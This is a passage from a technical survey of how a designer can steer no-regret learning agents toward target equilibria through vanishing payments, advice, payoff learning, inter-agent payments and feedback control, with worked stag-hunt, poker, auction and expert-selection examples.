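In a game where everyone moves once per round, the designer pays a learner only if the learner plays its part in the target. The payment is a small bonus α if all the others play their parts too, and 1 + α if any of them doesn't.

Whatever the other learners do, complying with the target is better for a learner than any other action by at least α. If the others all comply, the learner's own part is already a best response, because the target is a Nash equilibrium, and the bonus adds the margin of α. If someone departs from the target, complying could earn the learner up to 1 less than another action, since 1 is the whole range of payoffs. The extra payment of 1 covers that loss, and the bonus again adds the margin. A no-regret learner therefore can't keep choosing other actions for very long.

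The large promise comes from Dov Monderer and Moshe Tennenholtz's earlier work on k-implementation, where k is the amount an outsider must actually pay to make a chosen outcome everyone's dominant choice. This amount is the sum of what each player could gain by deviating alone. Mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma costs 4 per round, since each player would gain 2 by defecting, while a pure Nash equilibrium costs nothing. Monderer and Tennenholtz required only that the chosen action never be worse than another, so a no-regret learner can keep playing an action that ties with it. The bonus α breaks such ties.

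In the stag hunt from the first section, now with two learners and stag as the target, a lone stag hunter earns 2 less than a hare hunter would, so a promise of 2 plus the bonus is enough.

| A learner's payoff, including payments | Other hunts stag | Other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Hunts stag | 4 + α | 2 + α |
| Hunts hare | 3 | 2 |

The bonus is unnecessary in this game because hunting stag already yields 1 more than hunting hare when the other player hunts stag. The designer can promise a payment of 3 to anyone who hunts stag while the other player hunts hare, and pay nothing otherwise.

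Suppose both learners play the action with the higher total and have hunted hare for 10 rounds, so hare is 20 ahead for each. With the promise, stag would earn 3 against a hare hunter while hare earns 2, so the gap closes by 1 per round. After 20 more rounds, both learners switch to stag, and each then earns 4 per round instead of 2. The designer has paid nothing, because neither learner ever hunted stag alone. In the first section, a designer that had to hunt stag itself gave up 40 points to move one such learner.

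The learners in this example are easier to steer than most because they have identical histories and take account of payments for actions they didn't choose. If one switched before the other, the designer would pay 3 per round until the other switched too. A learner that sees only the rewards it receives would have to try stag before the promised payment could affect it.

The designer can still bound its total payments to other no-regret learners. If each learner's total regret is at most 100 points over 10,000 rounds, each hunts hare at most 100 times on average, because hunting hare is always worse by at least 1 point. The designer then pays each learner at most 300 points, or 0.03 per round.

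When the target leaves a learner indifferent, the designer needs the bonus α, and the bound is weaker. A learner with total regret R departs from the target in at most R/α rounds. The designer pays each learner about α per round for compliance, plus 1 to each compliant learner whenever another departs. A larger bonus means fewer departures but costs more in rounds when every learner complies. With regret of order √T, the best α makes both the average payment and the directness gap of order T^(−1/4).

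This is slow, since halving both takes 16 times as many rounds. Zhang, Farina and colleagues give an explicit bound for two learners with regret √T. With payoffs ranging only from 0 to 1, the bound is 0.57 after 10,000 rounds and 0.057 after 100 million. They did not try to tighten the constants, so actual payments may be much lower.

### Why a fixed total budget fails

The total payment has to grow with T, even though the average payment per round goes to zero. Zhang, Farina and colleagues proved this with a two-player coordination game, and the same argument works in the stag hunt.

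Suppose the designer has a total of 1,000 points to spend. The learners look at the game with the current payments added. If hunting hare together is still an equilibrium, they do so and have no regret. It stops being an equilibrium only if the designer offers one of them more than 2 points for hunting stag alone. That learner then hunts stag alone and the designer has to pay, which can happen fewer than 500 times before the points run out. The learners hunt hare in all other rounds.

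The learner left hunting hare may regret some of those 500 rounds, but its regret can't exceed a fixed total, which is negligible in a long enough game. So a designer with a fixed budget can't steer these learners, even though they are no-regret. Like the result about the learner that hides its payoffs, this one concerns learners built to frustrate the designer, whereas the designer needed no budget to steer the two learners that kept totals.

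### When the designer sees only the path of play

In poker or a negotiation, players move several times, so a strategy is a complete plan for every situation that might arise. If the designer can see these plans, it can pay each learner the difference between what its plan would have earned against compliant opponents and what it earned against the actual ones. It adds the bonus and, to keep the payment from going negative, an amount the learner can't influence. Each learner then has the same incentives as if everyone else complied, and the rate is again T^(−1/4).

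Usually the designer sees only the moves that the players actually made. Zhang, Farina and colleagues proved that no fixed cap on the payment per round is then enough for every game. Their example is a stag hunt with n hunters, each of whom chooses without knowing which of two situations it is in:

- With probability n/(n + 1), a single hunter picked at random is on its own. It earns 1/2 from hare and nothing from stag.
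- With probability 1/(n + 1), there is a group hunt. The hunters choose in turn, starting with a random one. The first to choose hare ends the hunt and everyone gets nothing. If all choose stag, each earns 1.

The best equilibrium is for everyone to hunt stag, but everyone hunting hare is also an equilibrium. Suppose 40 hunters are all hunting hare and the designer wants one of them to switch. The designer could pay that hunter to hunt stag while the others hunt hare, but it would have to keep paying once everyone hunted stag, so its average payment would not approach zero.

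The designer's only other option is to promise a payment for group hunts in which this hunter goes first and chooses stag, and the next hunter chooses hare. That never happens at the target, so the designer eventually pays nothing. But it is also 40 times rarer than being alone, so the promised payment has to be at least 40 × 1/2 = 20, or twenty times the highest payoff in the game. For any cap on payments, a game with enough hunters requires a payment above the cap. A designer that sees full plans avoids the problem because it can pay a lone hunter for stag only while the others still plan to hunt hare.

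The designer can solve this by promising a payment that grows with the length of the game, T. If the path of play contains no departure from the target, the designer pays every learner a small amount α. Otherwise, it pays a large amount P to each learner that has not departed. With P of order T^(1/8) and α of order T^(−1/8), the average payment is of order T^(−1/8), so halving it requires a game 256 times as long. The directness gap still shrinks at the rate T^(−1/4).

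The proof is harder than before because whether complying is better now depends on what the others do. It first shows that two learners can't often depart on the same path, since either could collect P by complying. Once joint departures are rare, each learner faces roughly the same incentives as at the target, where complying is best.

### Why mixed targets need advice

Payments alone can't always steer learners to a mixed equilibrium. Suppose two learners each gain 1 when their actions match and lose 1 when they differ, and the designer wants both to toss a fair coin, perhaps because a third party suffers when they match. The learners could always play an equilibrium of the game with payments, choosing a pure one when it exists. If the payments are small, they settle on matching actions and have no regret. To eliminate both matching equilibria, the designer has to promise more than 2 for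 a mismatch. Zhang, Farina and colleagues showed that it then actually has to pay substantial amounts round after round.

The designer can avoid this problem by tossing the coins itself and privately telling each learner what to play. "Follow the advice" is a pure strategy, so the earlier schemes apply to it at the same rates. A learner told to play A knows only that the other learner is equally likely to play either action, so it loses nothing by obeying, and the bonus makes obeying strictly better.

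Advice also lets the designer reach correlated equilibria, and if the designer knows something the learners don't, it can base its advice on that information. In the product example from the section on auctions and contracts, such a designer could steer the receiver to follow its recommendations without assuming from the start that the receiver will do so.

Earlier work relied on public advice without payments. Maria-Florina Balcan, Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour suggested in 2009 that an authority could use an advertising campaign to move behaviour from a bad equilibrium to a better one. In a later protocol by Balcan and others, only some of the players receive advice. They follow it at first, even against their own interest, while the other players best-respond. The protocol reaches an approximately optimal state. The payment schemes assume much less about how players behave, but they require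 money.

A designer that knows its objective but not the best equilibrium can compute that equilibrium while it steers, by running its own no-regret algorithm over possible advice. This avoids solving a linear program beforehand, which in a large game takes far more computation than one step of a learning algorithm. The designer's algorithm favours advice that serves the objective and penalises advice that some learner would gain by disobeying. The designer has to keep the penalty large relative to the objective, or the advice may settle on something that isn't an equilibrium. The large penalty slows the convergence rate to T^(−1/6).

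The table gives Zhang, Farina and colleagues' rates for learners with regret of order √T.

| Setting | Average payment | Directness gap | Longer game needed to halve the payment bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| One move each, or full plans visible | T^(−1/4) | T^(−1/4) | 16 times |
| Only the path visible | T^(−1/8) | T^(−1/4) | 256 times |
| Target computed along the way, full plans visible | T^(−1/6) | T^(−1/6) | 64 times |

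### Targets that are not equilibria

A designer may want an outcome that isn't an equilibrium even with advice. In *A Soft Inducement Framework for Incentive-Aided Steering of No-Regret Players*, Yorulmaz, Velicheti and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in a game where two players each decide whether to invest. A player who doesn't invest earns nothing, and a player who invests alone earns z. If both invest, each earns z plus a term that is positive in a good state of the world and negative in a bad one. The designer knows the state, sends a public signal about it, and wants both players to invest every time.

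Suppose z is 1, the two states are equally likely, and the extra term is +1 in the good state and −4 in the bad one. If both players always invest, each averages 1 + 0.5 − 2 = −0.5 per round. Signals can move this loss between rounds but can't remove it, so at least one signal must leave a player better off not investing. The designer therefore must pay each player at least 0.5 per round for as long as the game lasts. Yorulmaz and colleagues proved more generally that neither signals alone nor signals combined with payments whose average shrinks to zero can reach every target in this setting. Their scheme makes investing the better choice even in the bad state, which would take more than 3 per round here.

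Signals can still speed up steering. In this method, the designer announces its signalling rule before the repeated game starts, and the players work out a good response to it, which gives their learning algorithms a better starting point. If a player starts with probability 0.9 on the best of two actions instead of 0.5, the bound on its departures from the target falls by about 28 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. The improvement is a constant factor, so it doesn't change how fast the bound shrinks with T.

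### Experiments with payments

Zhang, Farina and colleagues tested the path-only scheme on three-player Kuhn poker (a tiny version of poker) and on simple games of smuggling, battleships and ride-sharing. The learners used CFR+, a standard no-regret algorithm for such games. The designer computed the best equilibrium in advance, made no payments for the first ten iterations, and then started steering.

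Play moved towards the target in every game and for every type of equilibrium tested. In the theory, the promise P grows with T, but in most cases a constant P of 8 or less brought the learners to the exact equilibrium in a finite number of iterations. Larger promises worked faster but cost more. The designer also adjusted the bonus during play based on how far play was from the target, so the experiments support the general approach more than the particular settings in the theorem.

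Another experiment used a two-player stag hunt with a hidden random element. Without payments, Hedge learners that started from three of four marked points ended up at the worse equilibrium. With vanishing payments, learners that started from those three points reached the better one.

In most of these games the designer's objective was the learners' total payoff, so the learners gained as a group. But Kuhn poker is zero-sum, and there the designer steered towards the best equilibrium for the first player, so anything that player gained came from the other two. The method works equally well whether the designer wants to help the learners or harm them. A learner ends up with its payoff at the target plus a payment that shrinks towards zero, and this may be less than it would have earned without steering.

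### Learning the payoffs by paying

The schemes so far require the designer to know the learners' payoffs. *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) showed that the designer can use payments to discover these payoffs.

A designer may not be able to infer a learner's payoffs by raising the payment for one action until the learner switches to it, because the learner also responds to earlier payments. A learner that has already earned K points more than its best single action would have earned can play almost anything for the next K rounds and still have no regret. The designer may learn nothing about its payoffs from its behaviour during those rounds.

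Zhang, Chen and colleagues instead treat the payments as the designer's moves in a zero-sum game. The learner wants its payoff plus payment to be high, and the designer wants that sum to be low. The designer's payments must lie between 0 and 2 and average 1 across the learner's actions. Suppose the learner earns 0.7 from action a and 0.3 from action b, which the designer doesn't know:

1. The designer starts by paying 1 for each action. Action a is worth 1.7 to the learner and b is worth 1.3, so the learner soon favours a.
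2. After each round, the designer lowers the payment for whatever the learner played and raises the other. In a game of 10,000 rounds, its step size widens the difference between the payments by about 0.014 each time the learner plays a.
3. When the payments reach 0.8 and 1.2, both actions are worth 1.5. Any other permitted payments would leave one action worth more than that.

The payments may overshoot, since the learner's earlier rewards might keep it playing action a for a while. But when both sides of a zero-sum game have no regret, their average play approaches an equilibrium, so the designer's average payments approach 0.8 and 1.2. These differ by 0.4, the same as the difference in the learner's payoffs. The designer can choose each step without knowing the payoffs, using only what the learner did.

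A learner can't hide its payoffs from this method, though it could when the designer had only its own moves. If the learner played as if it preferred b, the designer would shift payment from b to a until playing b earned the learner a fixed amount less per round than playing a. Continuing to play b would then violate the learner's regret guarantee.

With several learners, the designer studies one at a time. It signals an action to each of the others and pays them 2 for playing it, while the learner under study gets a special signal and the varying payments. Repeating this for every combination of the others' actions reveals the whole game, up to differences that don't affect anyone's choices. The number of rounds is polynomial in the number of action combinations and grows as 1/ε², where ε is the permitted error. No method can improve on the 1/ε² rate, because a learner can act as if its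 payoffs were slightly different until its regret allowance runs out.

The designer pays throughout this phase, but the phase can take up a vanishing share of the game as the game gets longer. The designer then computes the best outcome for the estimated payoffs and steers the learners towards it, paying a little extra to cover the estimation error. Zhang, Chen and colleagues also allow payments to continue forever if the outcome is worth the money. Their benchmark is the highest average payoff, after payments, that the designer could get from any combination of advice and payments that gives the learners no reason to disobey the advice. The designer's average payoff comes within order T^(−1/4) of this benchmark. Against some no-regret learners, even a designer that knew every payoff from the start couldn't beat the benchmark by more than a vanishing amount per round.

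### Doing it from outcomes alone

Yorulmaz and Başar extended this to games with several moves where the designer sees only the final outcome and the path to it. They returned to testing different payments, and kept earlier rewards from affecting the results by showing the learners a new label, or context, for each test. They assumed that a learner keeps a separate memory for each context, so it starts from scratch when the context is new.

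The paper's stag hunt example shows how the search works. When the other learner hunts hare, a learner earns 0.6 from hunting hare and 0 from hunting stag, so the gap the designer has to find is 0.6. The designer pays the other learner 2 for hunting hare and tests two payments for hunting stag, 0.25 and 0.75. The learner rarely hunts stag at 0.25 and usually does at 0.75, so after allowing for error, the gap lies between 0.2 and 0.8. The designer then tests 0.35 and 0.65. The learner's behaviour at 0.65 may be inconclusive because that payment is so close to the true gap, but the test at 0.35 still raises the lower limit to 0.32. The designer always tests two payments so that at least one is far enough from the gap to give a clear result.

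This again takes on the order of 1/ε² rounds, ignoring logarithmic factors. In games with several moves, the bound also grows with the inverse square of how often the designer can bring about the situation it wants to study. For example, a situation that arises in one round in ten may take 100 times as many rounds to study as one that arises in every round.

The full algorithm mixes learning with steering. Out of 10,000 rounds, it uses about 1,000, scattered through the game, for tests, and it uses the latest estimates to improve its advice. Up to logarithmic factors, the directness gap and the shortfall from the designer's best equilibrium are of order T^(−1/4), and average payments are of order T^(−1/8). These rates match those for a designer that sees only the path but knows the payoffs and the target. Zhang, Farina and colleagues had left open whether a designer that sees only the path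 could compute its target along the way, and this result answers the question for learners with separate memories.

In 20 simulated runs of the stag hunt, the learners began following the designer's advice almost at once. The advice was close to random at first, so they moved towards hunting stag half the time, then towards always hunting stag as the advice improved. In ten runs of two-player Kuhn poker, payments and both gaps fell over 50,000 rounds of steering after a short unsettled period.

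Yorulmaz and Başar's method relies heavily on the assumption that learners keep a separate memory for each context. Their designer uses fresh contexts throughout the learning phase. A learner could also reasonably carry its experience from one context to the next, which could spoil the tests. Yorulmaz and Başar name weakening this assumption as an open problem. Zhang, Chen and colleagues also require no regret for each signal, but they need only one signal per action and a special one for the learner under study.

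### Players who pay one another's learners

Players in the game can also make the payments themselves. *Games with Payments between Learning Agents* (Kolumbus, Halpern and Tardos, 2024) studies games in which each player has a no-regret learner play on its behalf and decides in advance what that learner will pay the others after each outcome. The player pays from its own earnings, so it has to gain more than it spends.

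In the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, a learner that takes the other player's moves as given won't learn to cooperate, whatever those moves are, but a payment can change this. Suppose the first player promises to pay the other learner slightly more than 1 whenever that learner cooperates. The first player's own learner still defects, since the payment doesn't depend on its own move. Against a defector, the other learner now gets slightly more than 1 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so it learns to cooperate.

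| Per round | Payer | Other player | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| No payments | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| First player pays for cooperation | almost 4 | just over 1 | 5 |
| Extortion, factor 3 | 3.73 | 1.91 | 5.64 |

The payer does slightly better than it would with the extortion policy from the first section, and the other player does much worse, though both do at least as well as they would under mutual defection.

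The payer has no reason to buy mutual cooperation, which would bring the total to 6. It would have to pay the other player 2 per round to stop it defecting, leaving itself 3 − 2 = 1, the same as without payments. Kolumbus and colleagues show more generally that a player profits from buying a new outcome if everyone's total payoff rises by more than the sum of the amounts the other players require. Each of them requires the payoff from its best response to the new outcome minus its current payoff. If the new outcome is a Nash equilibrium with a higher total, at least one player always profits from buying it.

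They also proved that when both players in a two-player game choose their payment policies in equilibrium, neither ends up worse off than without payments. A player who would lose from the payments could cancel them by returning whatever it received and making none of its own. The result doesn't hold with three or more players, because a player can't cancel payments between two others.

It also doesn't extend to anyone outside the game, such as an auctioneer. In a second-price auction, where the winner pays the second-highest bid, the bidder with the highest value can pay the others a tiny amount to bid zero. It can also promise them a large sum if its own learner ever bids anything but its true value. This promise keeps the learner bidding that value and costs almost nothing. The auctioneer then earns nothing except what it collects while the bidders are still learning.

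In a first-price auction, the winner pays its own bid. The higher bidder's best simple payment is half of the other bidder's value, paid whenever the other bids zero. The table shows the result for mean-based learners when the item is worth 1 to one bidder and 0.5 to the other.

| First-price auction, per round | Higher bidder | Lower bidder | Auctioneer | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No payments | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
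| Higher bidder pays 0.25 for a zero bid | 0.56 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.91 |

Both bidders gain, and the auctioneer loses four-fifths of its revenue. Total welfare falls because the bidder who values the item half as much as the other now wins about 18 per cent of the auctions.

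## Controlling when the learner gets to learn

A designer can influence a learner without changing any payoffs by controlling when it gets feedback. In the first stag hunt example, the designer needed 20 rounds of stag to make up for 10 rounds of hare. If the designer had kept the learner from seeing those 10 rounds, a single round of stag would have been enough. Even when the designer can't block feedback, the outcome can depend on how quickly each side responds to the other.

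### Choosing among experts that are still learning

*Learning to Interact With Learning Agents* (Singla, Hassani and Krause, 2018) studies a designer that relies on several learners. In each round the designer, called the forecaster, picks one of N learners, called experts, takes the action that expert recommends and incurs a loss between 0 and 1. Only the chosen expert gets feedback and learns from the round. The paper's example is a website that recommends coupons from marketplaces such as Groupon, which are learning what discounts to offer.

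The designer wants to do nearly as well as if it had used the single best expert in every round. Ordinary regret doesn't measure this, because it uses the recommendations the experts made in the actual run. Suppose expert A loses 1 point per round until it has had 100 lessons and nothing after that, while expert B always loses 0.5. The designer tries A ten times, then uses B for the other 9,990 rounds, losing 5,005 points. Ordinary regret compares this with 5,000 for B and 10,000 for A, since the untrained A would have kept recommending bad actions. The designer's regret is then 5. But if the designer had chosen A every time, A would have finished learning and the total loss would have been only 100.

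### Why no designer can always match the best expert

More patience would solve that problem, but Singla and colleagues proved that it isn't always enough. If the designer can only choose among the experts, its shortfall can grow in proportion to T, even if it knows the experts' algorithms and sees the loss of every action, including those it didn't take.

The full proof is in *Learning to Use Learners' Advice* (2017), an earlier version of the paper. In it, one expert runs Hedge over two actions, a₁ and a₂, and the other always recommends b. The proof uses three loss sequences, and the table shows the losses per round in the main one for a game of 12,000 rounds.

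| Rounds | a₁ | a₂ | b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.51 |
| 3,001–6,000 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.485 |
| 6,001–11,000 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 11,001–12,000 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

The best action is a₁, with a total loss of 5,500. A designer that always chose the Hedge expert would come close to this, because the expert would see a₁ draw level with a₂ by round 6,000 and would move to a₁ soon after round 11,000. But the designer doesn't know which sequence it faces, and it has to guard against the other two:

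1. In rounds 1–3,000, a₂ is slightly better than b, so the designer has to choose the Hedge expert nearly every time. Otherwise its regret would grow in proportion to T on a sequence that starts the same way. By round 3,000 it has lost 30 points less than b would have.
2. In rounds 3,001–6,000, the Hedge expert still recommends a₂, because a₁ has such a bad record. Each time the designer chooses this expert, it loses 0.015 more than b would. In case it faces the sequence on which b turns out best, it can give up only the 30 points it has saved, so it can choose the Hedge expert in only about 2,000 of these 3,000 rounds. The expert misses 1,000 lessons, each of which would have moved a₁ half a point closer to a₂.
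3. In rounds 6,001–11,000, b is much worse and the designer goes back to the Hedge expert. Both of that expert's actions now lose the same amount, so a₁ stays 500 points behind in its record.
4. In the last 1,000 rounds, a₁ gains half a point per round and needs all of them to catch up. The expert recommends a₂ until the end.

The designer loses 5,985 points, 485 more than a₁ would have. It could have avoided this by choosing the Hedge expert throughout rounds 3,001–6,000, but it would then have been 15 points behind b at round 6,000, and this gap also grows in proportion to T. The theorem therefore shows that some loss per round is unavoidable, though it can be very small in this example.

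### Blocking feedback so that every expert learns at the same rate

Singla and colleagues next let the designer block the chosen expert's feedback. The coupon website could do this because it stands between the customers and the marketplaces. Their algorithm, LIL (short for Learning to Interact with Learners), gives each expert a weight that starts at 1, and it uses a constant η between 0 and 1. In each round, the designer does the following:

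1. It chooses expert j with probability pⱼ = (1 − η) × (j's share of the total weight) + η/N.
2. It takes the action that this expert recommends and observes the loss ℓ.
3. It records an estimated loss of ℓ/pⱼ for the chosen expert and 0 for the others. On average, each expert's estimate equals the loss its recommendation would have caused.
4. It multiplies each expert's weight by exp(−η × estimated loss / N).
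5. It lets the chosen expert see its feedback with probability η/(N pⱼ) and blocks it otherwise.

The first four steps are the standard EXP3 algorithm. The fifth makes the experts learn at the same rate, because expert j learns in each round with probability pⱼ × η/(N pⱼ) = η/N, however often the designer chooses it. With two experts and 12,000 rounds, the recommended η is about 0.055. If the designer chooses one expert 90 per cent of the time, that expert sees its feedback in about 3 per cent of the rounds in which it is chosen, and the other does in about 27 per cent. Each expert learns about 330 times in total.

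These lessons are a random sample of the whole game. In the example above, the Hedge expert would now miss lessons at the same rate in every period, instead of mainly in the one that favoured a₁. By round 11,000, a₁ and a₂ would be about level in its record, as they would be with full feedback.

The experts also have to learn from little feedback. Suppose an expert that learns in every round has regret of order T^β over T rounds. Singla and colleagues assume that if it learns in only a random share α of the rounds, its regret per round is no worse than in a game of αT rounds with full feedback. They call this property smooth learning and prove that it holds for online mirror descent, the family of algorithms that includes Hedge, and for projected gradient steps. For Hedge, β is 1/2, so learning in a quarter of the rounds doubles the bound on total regret.

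A larger η gives the experts more lessons but makes the designer choose more experts at random. Ignoring the number of experts and logarithmic factors, the random choices cost about ηT and the slower learning costs about T^β/η^(1−β). The two balance when

η = T^(−(1−β)/(2−β)), which gives regret of order T^(1/(2−β))

If the experts have nothing to learn, β is 0 and the regret is of order √T, the same as for EXP3. For Hedge experts, the regret is of order T^(2/3). Over 12,000 rounds that is about 524 points, ignoring constants, which is more than the designer lost in the example. The guarantee therefore becomes useful only in longer games.

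In simulations with the losses in the table, LIL's regret grew like T^0.62, in line with the bound, while the regret of EXP3 without blocking grew in proportion to T. When the losses were random with fixed averages, EXP3 did better, with regret growing like T^0.47 compared with T^0.56 for LIL. If the averages never change, an expert can make up for missed feedback later, so blocking only slows its learning. A designer should block feedback only if it expects conditions to change.

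The guarantee covers only the designer's losses. Singla and colleagues give the experts no payoffs of their own, but a real marketplace would probably object to seeing the results of only 330 of 12,000 rounds.

### Changing the losses the experts see

*Corralling a Band of Bandit Algorithms* (Agarwal, Luo and colleagues, 2016) studies nearly the same problem, but has the designer alter the feedback instead of blocking it. It also proves an impossibility result, using two peculiar experts that each settle on an action after a single observation. Singla and colleagues' impossibility result is more worrying because it needs only Hedge.

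Agarwal and colleagues' algorithm, CORRAL, reports a loss of ℓ/p to the chosen expert and 0 to the others, where ℓ is the chosen expert's actual loss and p is the probability that the designer chose it. If p is 0.1 and the actual loss is 0.5, the expert receives a loss of 5 one time in ten and 0 otherwise, which averages 0.5. In the example above, a designer that chose the Hedge expert with probability two-thirds in rounds 3,001–6,000 would multiply the expert's losses by 1.5 before reporting them. On average, this would make up for the rounds in which the expert wasn't chosen.

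The reported losses are very large when p is small. Agarwal and colleagues therefore assume that an expert's regret grows at most in proportion to the largest value of 1/p, and they have the designer keep 1/p small. EXP3 without random exploration does this badly because it cuts a poorly performing expert's probability exponentially. Adding enough exploration to fix this raises the regret to T^(2/3).

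Under CORRAL's update, 1/p grows only linearly with an expert's losses, where p is the probability of choosing that expert. Suppose there are two experts, and one's total loss times the learning rate is 20 higher than the other's. Plain EXP3 would choose the worse expert about once in 485 million rounds, while CORRAL's update would choose it about once in 21. CORRAL also raises an expert's learning rate whenever its probability falls below a new threshold, so the designer returns to it faster if it improves.

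If the experts have regret of order √T, so does the designer, ignoring logarithmic factors and the dependence on the number of experts. LIL's guarantee is T^(2/3). Over 10,000 rounds, before constants, the designer's regret is about 100 points instead of LIL's 464. But the designer has to set its learning rate to suit the expert it wants to match. In one of Agarwal and colleagues' cases, an expert with regret √T is paired with one with regret T^(2/3), and the designer's guarantee against the second expert is only T^(3/4).

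LIL requires less of the experts, because the designer only has to tell an expert whether to learn from a round, which takes one bit. A human expert, or a pricing algorithm whose only feedback is whether a customer bought, may have no way to use a loss of 5. Singla and colleagues leave open whether blocking alone could reduce the regret to √T.

Later work did better by assuming that rewards come from fixed distributions. Arora, Marinov and Mohri (2021), in *Corralling Stochastic Bandit Algorithms*, gave methods whose regret is no worse than that of the best expert with access to the best action. Their bound depends on the gap between the best action's average reward and those of the other actions.

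Another approach, regret balancing, always uses the expert with the lowest estimated total regret so far. If an expert's regret after n rounds of use is d√n, keeping the totals equal gives an expert with d = 2 a quarter as many rounds as one with d = 1. Weak experts therefore get less practice, but the designer never abandons them. Afshar, Zhang and Pacchiano (2026), in *Bayesian Online Model Selection*, report that earlier versions of this method have regret of order

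d\*M√T + d\*²√(MT)

where M is the number of experts and d\* is the best expert's d. Their own version reduces the second term to √(MT), provided that the designer knows the probability distribution from which nature draws the environment. It leaves the experts' feedback untouched. This doesn't contradict Singla and colleagues' impossibility result, because it assumes that the environment stays fixed, whereas the losses in their example change from one period to the next.

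### Keeping up with a partner that changes slowly

In other problems, the designer has no control over feedback but can rely on the learner changing slowly. *Learning to Collaborate in Markov Decision Processes* (Radanovic, Devidze and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a car's autopilot and a human driver who is still getting used to it. The two share a reward and play T episodes of many moves each. Each commits to a policy for the episode and sees the other's policy afterwards. The designer doesn't know how its partner learns, only that the partner's policy changes by at most order T^(−α) from one episode to the next.

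Old experience can mislead the designer because the partner's behaviour affects both the rewards and the situations that arise. The algorithm therefore uses only the last Γ episodes. For each situation, it runs a method similar to Hedge on the actions' long-run values, counting the latest episode twice as a guess about the next one. It does this for every window from 1 to Γ episodes and averages the resulting policies. The averaging prevents abrupt changes in the designer's policy, which a human partner might react to badly.

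The designer's regret is of order T^(1−3α/7), or T^(1/4) if α is above 7/4. If the partner changes by about 1/√T per episode and there are 10,000 episodes, the window is about 14 episodes long and the regret bound is about 0.14 points per episode, before constants. If the partner can change substantially in every episode (α = 0), the problem is at least as hard as learning parity with noise, which most researchers believe no fast algorithm can do.

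Low regret means only that the designer did well given what its partner did. To bound the joint reward, Radanovic and colleagues assume that there is a best pair of policies whose designer half works tolerably with any partner. If W is the pair's actual average reward and OPT is the best possible, this policy earns at least λ·OPT − μ·W on average. A no-regret designer does at least as well as that policy in the long run, so

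W ≥ λ·OPT − μ·W, and therefore W ≥ λ/(1 + μ) × OPT

With λ = 0.9 and μ = 0.2, the pair gets at least 75 per cent of the optimum, apart from errors that vanish as the number and length of the episodes grow. Both gain because they share the reward. But the designer only adapts here and doesn't choose policies for their effect on what the partner learns.

### How relative speed decides who leads

The Stackelberg value assumes that the designer commits and the learner responds. Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, showed that these roles depend on how often each side updates. The side that updates less often becomes the leader, because the other side has time to settle on its best response between those updates.

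In the work of Zrnic and colleagues, the designer is an institution that classifies people, and the learners are the people who adapt to the classifier. A spam filter that stays the same for months leads, because spammers can tailor their emails to it. If the filter retrains every few hours and the spammers change tactics once a week, the spammers lead. They also cite a study of ride-sharing drivers who logged off together to trigger higher fares and then logged back on. The platform's pricing algorithm reacted so quickly that the drivers could plan around it.

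The designer can choose whether to lead or follow by choosing how quickly it updates its model. To lead, it deploys a slightly altered model, waits for people to adapt, measures its loss and adjusts the model accordingly. If its loss after people adapt is a convex function of the model, its regret over T such updates is of order T^(3/4). To follow, it keeps refitting the model to the latest data. People then have to learn how the designer will respond to their behaviour, which is harder than responding to a fixed model.

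Both the designer and the learner may prefer the designer to follow. Suppose a bank predicts an applicant's outcome from one feature, and the correct weight on that feature is 1. Every applicant wants a high prediction and can inflate the feature by up to 2. The bank's loss is half the squared error, and the table leaves out the part of the loss caused by unavoidable noise.

| Who leads | Applicants inflate by | Bank's weight | Bank's loss | Rise in predictions |
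|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 2 | 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.4 |
| Applicants | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

When the bank leads, applicants inflate by the full 2 for any positive weight, so the bank protects itself by choosing a low weight. When the applicants lead, the bank responds to an inflation of s with a weight of 1/(1 + s²). The inflation then raises the prediction by s/(1 + s²), which is highest at s = 1, so the applicants inflate by only 1.

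The example depends on two strong assumptions. It treats the applicants as a single player, although one applicant among thousands can't affect the bank's model and so has no reason to hold back. It also assumes the bank's model has no constant term. With one, the bank could subtract any inflation common to all applicants.

Zrnic and colleagues proved a similar result for logistic regression in a setting where only people with a negative label inflate their features. Neither side does worse when the people lead. In simulations with an inflation limit of 2, both sides did strictly better with the people leading when 10 or 50 per cent of labels were positive. The order made no difference in the long run when the limit was 1 or when 90 per cent of labels were positive.

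So a designer that follows can earn more than its Stackelberg value. This is consistent with the limits in earlier sections, which apply to learners that judge their actions against the designer's past moves. The people in this model instead learn how the designer will react.

### Delaying the response to a far-sighted learner

When a designer wants to learn an agent's payoffs, the agent may look ahead. Suppose a buyer values an item at 0.7 and the seller asks 0.6. Refusing costs the buyer 0.1 now, but it may convince the seller to lower the price for many rounds. *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* (Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues, 2022) proposes that the designer wait before acting on what it sees.

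They assume that the agent discounts the future, so that a point one round from now is worth only γ points today, with γ below 1. If the designer commits to ignoring each response for D rounds, misleading it can bring the agent benefits only from D rounds later onwards. With payoffs between 0 and 1, these are worth at most

γ^D + γ^(D+1) + … = γ^D/(1 − γ)

so the agent never gives up more than this amount today. With γ = 0.9, a delay of 66 rounds reduces the possible benefit to below 0.01, and the buyer accepts the price of 0.6. With γ = 0.99, the same result takes 917 rounds. The method gives no protection against an agent that values all rounds equally, such as the learner that hides its payoffs from Zhang and colleagues' designer.

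Even with the delay, the agent's responses are only nearly best responses. When two actions are almost equally good for the agent, it may still choose the worse one to mislead the designer, so the designer's method has to tolerate errors near the boundaries between regions. Haghtalab and colleagues found such a method for security games with n targets. Earlier methods searched a separate region for each target and needed on the order of n³ queries. The new method needs roughly n, because all the regions share the same best solution when the defender uses its resources sparingly.

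The simplest way to create the delay is to run D copies of the learning method in turn, so that each acts only once every D rounds. But this can multiply the designer's regret by D. A better way is to plan a batch of actions in advance and update only between batches. For a seller with an unknown demand curve, the regret is then of order √T + 1/(1 − γ), up to logarithmic factors, so the agent's patience adds to the regret instead of multiplying it. If the designer doesn't know γ, it can run several copies with progressively longer delays and keep only the possibilities consistent with all of them. This works for pricing and security games, but the regret is again multiplied by a factor that grows with the agent's patience.

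### A leader that anticipates the response

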